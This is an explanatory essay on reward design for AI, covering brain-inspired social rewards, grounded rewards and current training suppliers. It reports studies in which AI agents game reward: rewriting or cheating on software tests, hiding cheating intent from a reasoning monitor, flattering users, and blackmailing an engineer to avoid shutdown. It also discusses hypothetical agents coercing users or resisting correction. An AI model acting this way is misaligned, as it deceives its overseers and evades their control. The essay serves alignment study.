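The same kind of predictor could respond to another person's feelings. In a 2025 version of *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes considers a predictor that has learned to predict a cringe when its owner gets punched in the stomach. When the owner sees someone else punched, the thought overlaps with the thought of being punched, so the predictor produces a weaker version of the same signal. Byrnes calls this a "transient empathetic simulation", which takes a fraction of a second and requires no effort or kindness.

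If the predictor kept learning all the time, this response would fade. Whenever another man got punched and the owner's own stomach was fine, the error would teach the predictor to tell the two situations apart. Byrnes's fuller account avoids this in four steps:

1. Innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking switch on a signal that another person is present. A predictor learns to switch on the same signal when its owner only thinks of someone.
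2. The signal briefly draws attention away from the owner's own bodily sensations. The part of the cortex that represents feelings then settles on whatever best fits the current thought, which is about the other person.
3. A second predictor turns this pattern into a signal that the steering part can use. It has learned only from its owner's feelings, and only while the owner was attending to them, so other people's feelings never teach it to stop responding.
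4. Because the signal for another person is on, the steering part treats the result as that person's feeling.

Byrnes illustrates this with an employee whose boss, Zoe, is tyrannical. One predictor takes its input from what the employee sees. It has learned that conversations with Zoe are stressful, so it raises the employee's stress when Zoe approaches. A second predictor takes its input from the cortex's representation of feelings and responds if Zoe seems stressed. Together, the two predictors indicate how a situation feels to the employee and how it seems to feel to Zoe.

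On this account, social instincts can respond directly only to feelings. The steering part has signals for pain, stress and temperature but no representation of saxophones, so it can't use the fact that Zoe is looking at one. A care robot built this way could respond to its best guess that a patient was hiding his pain, but it would have no direct reaction to dangerously high blood pressure in a patient who felt fine.

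The steering part then turns the other person's apparent feeling into a reward, roughly as follows:

reward = importance of the encounter × friendliness × the other person's apparent pleasure

Friendliness is positive for friends and negative for enemies. Suppose the importance is 2 and the other person is in pain, which counts as a pleasure of −0.5. If friendliness is 1, the reward is −1, and the observer wants to help. If friendliness is −1, the reward is +1, and the observer enjoys the other person's pain. The same circuit could therefore produce both compassion and spite.

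Byrnes is sure of the innate detectors and the predictors, is fairly confident about the role of attention, and calls the particular social circuits speculative. Nobody has found the neurons that would carry the signal for another person. He suggests finding the brain's face detector first, then testing each group of neurons it sends signals to.

Rats offer some support, since they will free a trapped rat, but only if they feel friendly towards it. But Byrnes concedes that a simpler mechanism could explain this helpfulness. Happy rats might squeak in a way that other rats find rewarding. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he says his hypotheses need much more experimental data, especially maps of the brain's wiring.

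### Approval reward

People want others to feel good in general, and to feel good about them in particular. Byrnes thinks the same circuit produces both desires. It responds most strongly when someone makes eye contact with the learner or says hello, and at those moments that person is usually thinking about the learner. Over time, the learner comes to want others to feel pleased when they think about him. Byrnes calls this effect *approval reward*, and the more general pleasure in a friend's happiness *sympathy reward*.

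*Social drives 2* (Byrnes, 2025) traces many kinds of behaviour to approval reward. This reward makes people want to help, because those they help feel grateful to them. It also leads people to hide problems, compete for credit and flatter each other. People care most about the approval of those who seem important to them, so 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds.

Because the predictors respond to thoughts, a person gets a small reward from imagining how an admired friend would react. Byrnes guesses that some people do this 10,000 times a day, and he identifies the result with pride. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* gives the example of someone who comes to take pride in being honest because their role models celebrate honesty. That person has a reason to tell the truth even if nobody could discover a lie.

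One reader of *Social drives 2* doubted that approval could explain why people punish others for breaking social rules. The reader argued that punishing a liar wins approval only if onlookers already take it as a sign that the punisher values honesty, so something else must have started the practice. Byrnes replied that ordinary conflicts could have started it. If one sister wants pizza and the other wants sushi, each may get angry with the other for standing in her way. Once people have learned that anger reveals what someone cares about, getting angry at a liar can win the approval of anyone who admires honesty. Byrnes admits that he hasn't worked out how the anger in ordinary conflicts arises.

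### Rewards for behaviour and rewards for thoughts

Byrnes calls a reward function *behaviourist* if it depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world. The nurse's button is behaviourist because she presses it based on what she can observe. Sympathy and approval rewards are not, because they depend on what the learner is thinking.

The difference matters most when nobody is watching the robot. Suppose that neglecting a patient saves the robot effort worth 0.30, and that the nurse catches one in five cases and gives a reward of −1 each time. Neglect then earns the robot 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 on average, and a robot that learned to avoid being caught would earn the full 0.30. Suppose instead that the robot gets −1 whenever it knows that a patient is suffering. Neglect then earns it 0.30 − 1 = −0.70, and hiding it from the nurse doesn't change the reward.

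*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) makes the same point with a thought experiment. An all-powerful being offers someone a series of bargains that harm aliens too far away for anyone on Earth to find out. The first puts a speck of dust in one alien's eye and prevents 100,000 cases of HIV. A later one destroys a planet of billions of happy aliens in exchange for a bubble tea for the person's spouse. Byrnes would accept the first bargain and refuse the later one, because he finds the thought of the aliens' suffering immediately unpleasant. An AI with a behaviourist reward function gets no such penalty for harm that goes unnoticed. If it gains by breaking rules without getting caught, training teaches it to do so more often.

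Making a reward depend on thoughts is not enough to make an agent kind. Curiosity also depends on thoughts, and Byrnes thinks it makes AI systems harder to align. An agent can also game such a reward by controlling what it thinks about. People sometimes avoid the discomfort of sympathy by not thinking about the person who is suffering. The robot gets its penalty of −1 only when it thinks about its patient, so it could avoid the penalty by thinking only about the water jugs.

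### Doubts about using it in AI

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes considers what would happen if designers gave these rewards to an AI that learned and planned as a brain does. An AI with only sympathy reward might want people to feel as much pleasure as possible, and strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. He hopes that approval reward would counteract this, because in humans it also leads to respect for other people's wishes. But a powerful AI that wanted admiration could brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could adore it even more.

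Pride might prevent this, since it doesn't always depend on what real people think. Someone can care about how they would look to a favourite cartoon character, and they can't brainwash a fictional character. But people who never face any check on their power often behave badly, which suggests that pride may sometimes need support from a real risk of getting caught. An AI far more capable than people could make plans with almost no such risk. Byrnes argues both sides and concludes that some virtuous motives could survive a great imbalance of power, but only if designers set them up correctly.

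The AI might also learn to want the wrong kind of approval. Suppose the designers have it seek the approval of an honest man called Hugh. Hugh reacts to the impression the AI makes, so he may sometimes approve when it has been dishonest. Byrnes therefore expects the AI to learn "coming across as honest" before it learns "honesty". An AI whose goal is to come across as honest would be willing to lie to Hugh.

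Byrnes therefore prefers another route to pride. In his example, a man called Bob loves the taste of wine, comes to admire others who share his enthusiasm, and takes pride in being like them. Bob might instead have taken up wine because his friends admire people who know about it, but that is not the route Byrnes favors. Byrnes would give an AI an innate dislike of being confused, hoping this would grow into pride in explaining things clearly and honestly, as Bob's love of the taste grew into pride. He thinks his own honesty developed like this, and admits that this may be why he likes the idea. He also finds the mechanism convoluted and doubts that anyone would have thought of it without the human example.

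The designers would also have to decide whose feelings count. Human detectors for faces and voices can include too much or too little, so an AI with similar detectors might devote resources to the supposed feelings of teddy bears, or might care as little about people as most people do about bacteria. It also would not grow up in a human body, at human speed, among people who could keep it in check, so the same rewards might have different effects.

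To build the mechanism, designers would need to connect the reward to the AI's concepts of human emotions. They could copy the brain's method and give the AI emotions of its own, or they could train it on many hours of video, then find and label the concepts of joy and pain inside the trained system. Byrnes leans towards labelling, but worries about what happens to the labels as the AI keeps learning.

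### When concepts change

A predictor connects reward to particular patterns in the learner's world-model. If the world-model changes and the predictor does not, the connection can fail.

In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (last revised January 2026), Byrnes uses imprinting to illustrate a predictor that stops learning. Between 13 and 16 hours after a gosling hatches, a crude visual detector trains a predictor to recognize the gosling's mother. After that, the steering part sends the predictor an error of zero whatever happens, so the predictor stops changing. Byrnes offers this as an exercise in thinking about such circuits, since he hasn't studied the research on imprinting closely.

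A reader pointed out that the rest of the gosling's brain keeps learning, so the patterns that reach the predictor may change in meaning. Suppose the robot's concept of a suffering patient activates 40 units in its world-model, and the predictor gives each of them a weight of 1/40. When all 40 are active, the output is 1. If further learning moves the concept to a different set of units that includes only 20 of the old ones, the output for the same suffering falls to 0.5. If none of the old units remain, the output is 0. The thought of suffering then no longer affects the robot's reward, even though the robot may by then understand suffering better than before.

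The predictor needs to keep learning, but the crude detector that trained it can't recognise the more sophisticated concept, and Byrnes points out that there is no other independent source of correct answers. He considers training the predictor on its own output. Whenever it put the probability that its target was present above 95%, it would update as though that probability were 100%.

This could work if the 40 units changed one at a time. The output would drop to 39/40, or 97.5%, and the update would restore it to 1 before the next change. If three units changed at once, the output would drop to 92.5%, below the threshold, and the predictor would make no correction. The rule could also make mistakes permanent. If an actor pretending to be healthy made a predictor for healthy patients 96% confident, the update would raise its confidence to 100%. Byrnes thinks such a predictor might keep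 following the right target or gradually start responding to patterns in noise.

He also thinks brains might not have this problem. Artificial networks often lose old knowledge when they learn something new, while brains seem to do this less. Animals might also replace a mechanism before it fails. An adolescent goose, for example, could stop relying on its memory of its mother and start staying near any geese it knows well.

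### Whether to stop updating

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes separates learning facts from learning what to want, as he does with the reward button. An AI has to keep learning facts, but its designers could choose to limit how its desires change.

If the designers let an AI's desires keep changing, the desires match the reward function more and more closely, including its errors, which Byrnes calls *over-sculpting*. For example, an AI whose reward depends on human feedback might eventually learn to kidnap people's families to force them to give positive feedback. In *under-sculpting*, the designers stop the changes and the AI keeps whatever desires it had at that moment, which may be crude or mistaken.

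Suppose the care robot spends its first month with patients recovering from knee surgery and learns to want them out of bed. If its designers stop the updates after that month, it may later try to make a patient with a broken spine stand. If they continue the updates for a year, it learns to let that patient rest, but it also has time to discover that combing his hair before the nurse's visit earns a reward pulse.

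There may be no good moment to stop in between. Stopping early would help if the robot learned the intended value first and the errors in the reward only later. The researcher John Wentworth has suggested that something like this could happen, because the intended value may be a simpler idea than the process that produces the feedback. Byrnes doubts it, because he doesn't think "don't be misleading" is simpler than "don't get caught being misleading". He expects an AI to learn the second idea first, and so to have the wrong desire from the start, because people react when they catch someone misleading them.

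Byrnes thinks any useful limit would have to be selective. One option is to find the concept of human flourishing inside a trained AI and manually give it a very high value. The AI could still acquire other desires, but its designers would keep them too weak to compete. The AI might also protect its own desires, just as some people avoid cigarettes because they don't want to become addicted. This would help if the AI already had good desires, but it would also prevent people from correcting bad ones.

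Human compassion may use a third kind of limit. Byrnes suggests that the predictor that recognises other people also responds to thoughts of absent people, but learns only when people are actually present. Otherwise, someone who gained by betraying absent friends might gradually stop thinking of them as people with feelings.

A predictor that triggers the reaction it predicts can also get stuck on a wrong prediction. If the idea of a spider is enough to cause fear, harmless garden spiders cause fear too, and this fear reinforces the prediction. The blogger Scott Alexander called such beliefs "trapped priors" in 2021. Encountering thousands of harmless spiders may not correct them, although carefully planned exposure therapy sometimes does.

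The most serious problem with stopping the updates is that the value has to apply to situations that did not exist when the AI learned it. "Human flourishing" is a loose set of associations that can conflict in a new situation. For example, talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of his faith might make him happier while taking away much of what gives his life meaning. A person unsure about such a case can think it over and notice how its different aspects feel. An AI with a fixed concept has no human instincts to consult, so it might decide almost at random.

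Byrnes thinks people underestimate this danger because they use the word "flourishing" partly as a synonym for "good". When people judge whether a strange future would count as flourishing, they draw on all their moral feelings, so the concept seems easy to apply to new cases. The AI would have the concept without those feelings.

A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* argues that language models already reason well about unusual moral cases, using what they have absorbed from human writing. The commenter adds that people also learn much of their morality from culture, since instinctive compassion did not stop most people in history from accepting slavery, even when they saw slaves suffer every day. Byrnes's essay already addresses the first point by noting that human writing is full of science fiction and readers' reactions to it, so a strange scenario may not be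 as new to a language model as it seems. The historical point is harder to dismiss because it casts doubt on whether human instincts would guide an AI well even if it had them.

In 2026 Byrnes changed his mind about part of this. He had come to associate stopping the updates with kindness, but he now thinks it produces things like phobias and excessive caution. People avoid harming distant aliens because their reward depends on believing the aliens are happy. If designers have to choose, he leans towards letting the AI's reactions keep changing, as people's do, and relying on the AI to look ahead and protect the values that matter to it. That would require the AI to have good values already.

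### When the supplier leaves

Children keep following many of their parents' rules after they leave home. A simple reward learner would stop, because its secondary rewards fade once the primary reward stops. Frieda Rong and Max Kleiman-Weiner propose an explanation in *Value Internalization* (2024). In their model, a caregiver rewards a learner for some kinds of behaviour, and the learner uses this feedback to train an internal model of the caregiver's rewards. When the caregiver is gone, the internal model supplies the rewards instead.

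In their simulations, the internal model prevented agents from unlearning what the caregiver had taught them. It also helped them behave as the caregiver would have wanted in tasks unlike those they had trained on. In an environment with several agents, learners internalized behaviour that benefited others.

Suppose the robot on the ward has learned that helping a patient is worth 1. That value would normally fade to almost nothing once the nurse leaves. But if an internal model gives a reward of 0.9 for helping, the value settles near 0.9 and the robot keeps helping.

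But the internal model can also be wrong, and nobody is left to correct it. If it gives 0.9 for a healthy patient and 1 for a patient with neatly combed hair, the robot will learn to prefer combing hair. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner found a similar weakness in agents that had incompletely internalized the caregiver's values, and they compare it to reward hacking. Such an agent exploits its own model of the caregiver rather than a nurse who might notice. A longer period with the caregiver could make the model more accurate, but it could also teach the learner the caregiver's mistakes.

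These simulations are an early test of whether a learned reward can persist after the caregiver who supplied it leaves. They don't show that the reward would survive large changes in the learner's concepts. An internal model would have the same weakness as the gosling's predictor if it stopped learning when the caregiver left, and would need a new source of correct answers if it kept learning.

People can also attach reward to a goal that someone has just described to them, even if no caregiver has rewarded them for it before. In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2025), Gaia Molinaro and Anne Collins propose that people first keep a new goal in working memory, which can hold only a little information at once, and check each result against the goal. This takes effort and leaves less capacity for learning which actions lead to the goal. With consistent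 practice, people reduce the goal to a simpler rule, store it in long-term memory and apply it automatically.

Six experiments supported this account. People learned less well as the number of possible goals grew, but learned better when a simple rule could summarise the goals. People who were quicker to process whether a result counted as a reward also tended to learn better, as one would expect if practice makes the judgement automatic.

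People can get from an abstract goal to a reward faster this way than through years of upbringing, since they can start from a description. This also resembles the robot's difficulty with its knee patients. A trainee nurse might begin with a long description of a healthy patient and end up checking only whether each patient is up and eating. The short rule would save her effort on most days, but it would miss a patient who was up and eating but hiding his pain.

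## Grounded rewards in current AI systems

The trainee nurse who ends up checking only whether each patient is up and eating has replaced a long description with two things she can observe. David Silver, who worked on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who developed temporal-difference learning, want AI systems to learn to make such replacements themselves. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) object to how developers usually reward language models. For example, an expert might rate a model's health advice before anyone has followed it, which they call "human prejudgement". The rating doesn't depend on how the advice affects anyone's health, and the model can't learn a strategy better than the rater can appreciate.

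They prefer rewards that measure consequences, which they call grounded rewards. A health assistant could get its reward from the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor from exam results. People can also supply grounded rewards if they report something that has already happened to them, such as how a cake tasted or how much a headache hurts. The nurse who presses her button once a patient is well gives a grounded reward. If she pressed it because she liked the robot's care plan, she would be prejudging.

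An accurate measurement may still be a poor guide to what the user wants, so Silver and Sutton propose learning the reward function as well. A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the world and outputs a reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, then adjust the combination based on how satisfied the user reports being. The measured signals guide most of the agent's learning, and a small amount of human feedback determines which signals count toward the reward.

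They think this would make some mistakes easier to correct. If an agent started turning everything into paperclips, for example, signs of human concern would change its reward function before it used up the Earth's resources. They accept that such agents would give people fewer chances to intervene, and that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

### The resting heart rate

In an April 2025 podcast, the interviewer Hannah Fry suggested to Silver that an agent rewarded for a low resting heart rate could earn a high reward by stopping the user's heart. Silver answered that the user's feedback would prevent this, because a user who began to feel uncomfortable would report it and the system would change its mix of signals. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

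Byrnes replied that the proposal does not solve the alignment problem. An agent rewarded for its user's fitness could force him to exercise by threatening to kill him, and could stop him from switching it off. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If it measures sleep, the agent could drug him. Adding the user's feedback to the reward gives the agent a reason to force him to give good feedback.

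Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward is a weighted sum of three signals.

| Plan | Steps recorded, in thousands | Hours of sleep recorded | Satisfaction reported, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest coaching | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Shaking the tracker, drugging the user and threatening him | 60 | 10 | 10 |

The second plan scores higher in every column, so it wins under any positive weights the system chooses. This is Byrnes's main objection to the two-level design. He compares the possible reward functions to a hundred-dimensional snake pit, where a clever way of choosing doesn't help because every choice is bad. Penalising ten hours of sleep wouldn't help either, because an agent that controls the dose can produce seven instead.

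But suppose the user can still complain freely, and reports a satisfaction of 1 under the second plan. With weights of 0.1 for steps, 1 for sleep and 2 for satisfaction, honest coaching earns 0.9 + 7 + 16 = 23.9 and the second plan earns 6 + 10 + 2 = 18. Silver's answer works in this case, but it depends on the user noticing the harm, reporting it honestly and getting the system changed in time. The agent must also be unable to sway the user, because he now supplies the signal.

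Byrnes agrees that noticing bad behaviour and editing the reward works today, and expects this approach to keep producing impressive and profitable systems for a while. He thinks it will fail once an agent can foresee the edit and plan around it. Such an agent might behave well until nobody could correct it. He also says the agent would lack anything like approval reward, whereas today's language models pick up some human decency by imitating human writing. Limiting the reward to the next hour would weaken the motive for long schemes, but it would also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

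One commenter objected that an agent learns its values while it is still too weak to coerce anyone, so training would never reward coercion. Byrnes compared this to expecting that a chess program will never discover queen sacrifices once it has learned not to lose its queen. The comparison is imperfect because a chess program can try thousands of bad sacrifices without consequence, while a failed threat would probably get the agent shut down. But an agent that plans with a good world-model might not need to learn coercion by trial and error.

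Byrnes is right that Silver and Sutton have no answer for an agent that can control its user's feedback. His claim that every mix of signals is dangerous is weaker, because he argues from examples and assumes a very capable agent that pursues its reward. Another commenter suggested that Silver might expect developers to have time to fix the problem before agents become that capable. Byrnes expects developers to suppress each warning sign and believe they have solved the problem.

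### Three suppliers

Developers of current AI systems mostly use three sources of reward. People can rate a model's answers directly, but they can't read the millions it produces in training, so developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people would choose and use its predictions as the reward. When a computer can check the work, such as a program or a calculation, the result of that check can serve as the reward.

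| Method | Supplier | Condition that tends to fail first |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | Users or paid raters | Judgement that the agent cannot sway |
| Reward model | A network trained on people's choices | Accurate judgement |
| Automatic check | A program, such as a set of software tests | Accurate judgement, or exclusive supply if the agent can edit the check |

Follow-through is rarely a problem for the two automated suppliers, because a computer can deliver a reward as soon as it has calculated one.

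### User ratings and a flattering model

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong in training.

In training, OpenAI combines many reward signals, each with its own weight, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. Its April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

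A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the signal from users' clicks scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If clicks have a weight of 20%, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.72 to 0.66. At a weight of 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64, so the model learns to flatter even though neither signal has become less accurate.

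Before the update's release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This trial was a poor second check because it relied partly on the same kind of click as the training. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision.

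OpenAI has not published an experiment that separates the effect of the clicks from that of the update's other changes, which included using fresher data and the model's memory of each user. The clicks are therefore a likely but unproven cause. *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks it is risky to train on thumbs-up data at all. OpenAI still considers the signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

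Silver expects user feedback to correct a badly chosen reward, but in this episode it probably helped to create one. However, a click made just after reading an answer is closer to prejudgement than to a report of consequences, because the user already knows whether the advice is pleasant but may not learn for weeks whether it was good. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Silver could also point out that OpenAI acted quickly, changing the model's instructions within three days and starting to restore the old version on the fourth. But GPT-4o had no way to resist the correction, and Byrnes doesn't expect that to be true of every future system.

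### Reward models that treat means as ends

A reward model can go wrong even if raters choose sensibly and nobody flatters them. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her choice alone doesn't show whether she prefers the taste of vegetables or dislikes them and eats them for her health. Her AI assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case, but look for a healthier ice cream in the second.

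Developers often train a reward model by showing people two short clips of behaviour and asking which is better. The usual method assumes that

probability of choosing clip A = σ(reward in A − reward in B)

where σ is a function that turns a difference into a probability. A difference of zero gives 50%, and a large positive difference gives nearly 100%. But people also consider what is likely to happen after a clip ends. In the model that Marklund and colleagues use, they compare totals:

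total for a clip = reward during the clip + value of the situation at its end

Here value means the future reward a person expects, as in a value function. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps from the same starting point, and the comparisons connect every situation, the reward learned from enough data is the value function plus a constant. With longer clips, the learned reward is some mixture of reward and value.

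The ward where the nurse mistakenly rewarded each step of treatment shows how much harm this can do. Each step of waiting has a true score of 0, treatment −1 and recovery 100, and a patient ready for treatment appears about once every 100 steps. If the robot does its job properly, the value of being in treatment is about 97 higher than that of waiting, because recovery is one step away, and the value of recovery is about 99 higher than that of waiting. A reward model trained on the nurse's sensible choices could therefore give about 97 for every step of treatment and 99 for recovery. A robot that keeps one patient in treatment forever would then earn 97 per step, while a robot that lets patients recover would earn (97 + 99) / 102, or about 1.9. The first robot would earn more reward despite having the worst possible true score, −1 per step.

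Even a slight mixture of value into the learned reward can make treating patients more rewarding than letting them recover. If the learned reward is 97% true reward and 3% value, each step of treatment earns about 1.9, compared with about 1.0 per step for letting patients recover. The nurse in the earlier example rewarded treatment too highly, but here she made no mistake. The harm comes from how the training method infers a reward from her choices.

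Marklund and colleagues' proof that this causes severe harm covers only their three-state example, and they think real reward models will mix reward and value less neatly. They expect trouble wherever the agent can't reach the best outcome often but can easily stay one step short of it. A 2018 agent playing *Montezuma's Revenge* did something like this. It had to use a ladder on its way to a key, but its reward model, trained on human feedback, gave high rewards for climbing, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

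Another hypothetical example is an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists often begin by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then gradually lengthen the time. A reward model trained on transcripts from good therapists might reward each short success. Because a cured patient leaves, the AI could collect more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever. Its provider would presumably notice and fix this, but the AI might then get stuck at some other stage of treatment.

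In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues described how designers who write a reward function by hand can avoid the trap. The robot could get a reward of 5 when a treatment starts and lose 5 when it ends, so that prolonging the treatment earns nothing extra. This rewards progress without changing which behaviour is best overall. Correcting a learned reward this way is harder, because the designer would first have to find out how much of it is expected future reward.

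### Software tests and agents that cheat

An agent that writes code can't flatter a software test, but it can exploit the test's limited accuracy by working out which answer will pass and writing a program that just prints it. If the agent can reach the test files, it can also replace them with ones that always report success, and the supplier then no longer has exclusive control of the signal.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reviews earlier experiments on models that learned to cheat during training. In one, by Baker and others, a monitor that read a model's reasoning could detect the cheating. After heavy training with the monitor's verdict as part of the reward, the model still cheated but wrote reasoning that hid its intent. Vaid also cites several studies, including a 2025 one by MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic, as evidence that reward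 hacking learned on some tasks can spread to unrelated ones.

Vaid's own 17 experiments used about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. The models' weights were fixed, so no reward changed them. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. It could submit correct code that failed the test, report the fault, or break its instructions by writing code that cheated to pass.

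When agents built on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the teams' instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not receive it. This fits the evidence that some models use their beliefs about a grader to decide what to do, although the agents here had no score to gain.

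Cheating then spread through the record. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat reduced the copying but didn't stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats in the record still cheated. So even if a supplier has a very low false-alarm rate, cheating can still spread when other agents see the work it rejects.

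Vaid considers whether agents might treat an accepted cheat as permission, or might learn from it a method that works when honest code fails. Both probably contribute. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a note was added that an audit had reversed the acceptance, although the cheating code was the same, so permission seems to matter. But most agents copied the cheat even when the record labelled it rejected. Showing lone agents a working cheat with no label or author also raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60.

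In networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one cheater and left all submissions unlabelled. After the cheater's first round, 11% of the agents cheated, and three rounds later 30% did. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% cheated after three rounds. Warnings were less effective once a cheat had been recorded as accepted. In a separate experiment with teams, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning if the cheat had been accepted, and 20% if it was unlabelled.

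The models differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid tested no other Anthropic model, but cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had a faulty test, so the figures don't measure how often cheating starts in ordinary work.

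Seeing an accepted cheat also affected an agent's next task. When the same conversation moved on to a different problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the effect was confined to the original conversation. The effect could last longer if developers trained later models on work that a team's tests had accepted, because the training data would then include cheats.

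### Training on reasons

A correct action can fit several goals, just as a reward pulse can. If a model refuses to blackmail someone in a training example, it might learn not to harm people, or it might learn only to avoid sending that kind of email. Explaining the refusal could narrow the possibilities.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, in fictional scenarios where it worked as an agent with a goal and had an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut it down. The model misbehaved in 22% of cases, averaged over three kinds of test. They then trained it on about 10,000 scenarios that closely resembled the tests and showed an AI behaving properly, but this reduced the rate only to 15%.

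They next wrote responses in which the AI also discussed its ethics and values. Training on these cut the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of similar responses cut it to about 1%. The AI behaved well in both cases, so the improvement came from something else in the responses. The AI gave its reasons in explanations to the user, not in its private reasoning.

The most efficient training data, which had little in common with the tests, showed an AI giving thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma, without having to act itself. About 3 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) of this data worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and a model trained on it also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct. By contrast, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly on test-like scenarios. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations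 very unlike those scenarios it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

These results don't fully isolate the effect of reasons. Claude produced the advice by drafting each response and then rewriting it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%, but rewriting can improve the advice as well as the explanation for it. A model might also learn to give admirable reasons without acting on them in situations the tests don't cover.

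Most of these experiments trained the model to imitate examples and used no reward. Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used the same scenarios in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards. They also found that nearly all the rewards for harmless behaviour in Claude 4's original training came from conversations in which the model had no tools. The model had learned to behave well in chat, but it didn't reliably do so when working as an agent. Adding descriptions of tools to the training conversations substantially reduced misbehaviour, even though the tools were useless for the task.

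Anthropic's reward model seems to have had the same gap. When Kutasov and colleagues used it to select good responses to the test-like scenarios, training on those responses worked even less well than the version that reached 15%. They think the reward model was poor at evaluating conduct in this setting. Similarly, a nurse who had only watched the robot talk to patients might misjudge how it gave them medicine.

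The documents a model has read also affect what it learns from later training. In another 2026 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained models on documents about their intended character before the usual training on examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical examples could learn different values if the earlier documents differed. Similarly, the same pulses could teach the care robot to want different things, depending on what it already believed about its role.

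### Rewards that follow a person's intent

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) describes a way to apply a learned reward in new circumstances by first working out what the person teaching the system was trying to achieve. A robot that learned on a knee ward to get patients out of bed would need to know why the nurse wanted them up before it worked with a patient who had a broken spine.

In one example, someone shows a robot arm how to put a paintbrush in a bag for an art class, and the robot learns a reward for packing paintbrushes. The next class has no paintbrush, only modelling clay, a toothbrush and a dish scrubber. A system that chooses by appearance picks the scrubber, which looks most like a paintbrush, while a system that chooses by words picks the toothbrush.

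GIFT compares the person's demonstrations with movements the person did not prefer, and uses a language model, GPT-4o, to summarise the difference as an intention such as "pack art supplies". When a new object appears, GPT-4o determines whether it serves that intention. If it does, the robot treats it like the paintbrush and applies the old reward. Otherwise, the robot treats it as irrelevant. The reward function stays fixed after training, so all adjustment happens while the robot is in use.

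Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four tasks with more than 50 objects, with different objects for training and testing. In the simulated tests, the system had to predict which of two movements a person would prefer, and a known rule stood in for the person's preferences. GIFT did 20% better than the next best method on packing a bag and filling a drawer, and 7% better on two simpler tasks. The rival methods included one that used a language model without first inferring the person's intention. Tests with a real robot arm gave similar results. For example, GIFT correctly favoured packing the clay.

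This is evidence that a reward can keep working when circumstances change if something connects it to the purpose behind the examples. It doesn't show whether a system would game such a reward, because the robot chose among ordinary movements and couldn't influence how the language model described an object. The method also depends on the language model stating the intention at the right level of generality, which it doesn't always do, and the system can't yet detect when it is uncertain and should ask. If the language model summarised the nurse's wishes on the knee ward as "get patients out of bed" rather than "help patients recover", the system would still try to make the man with the broken spine stand.
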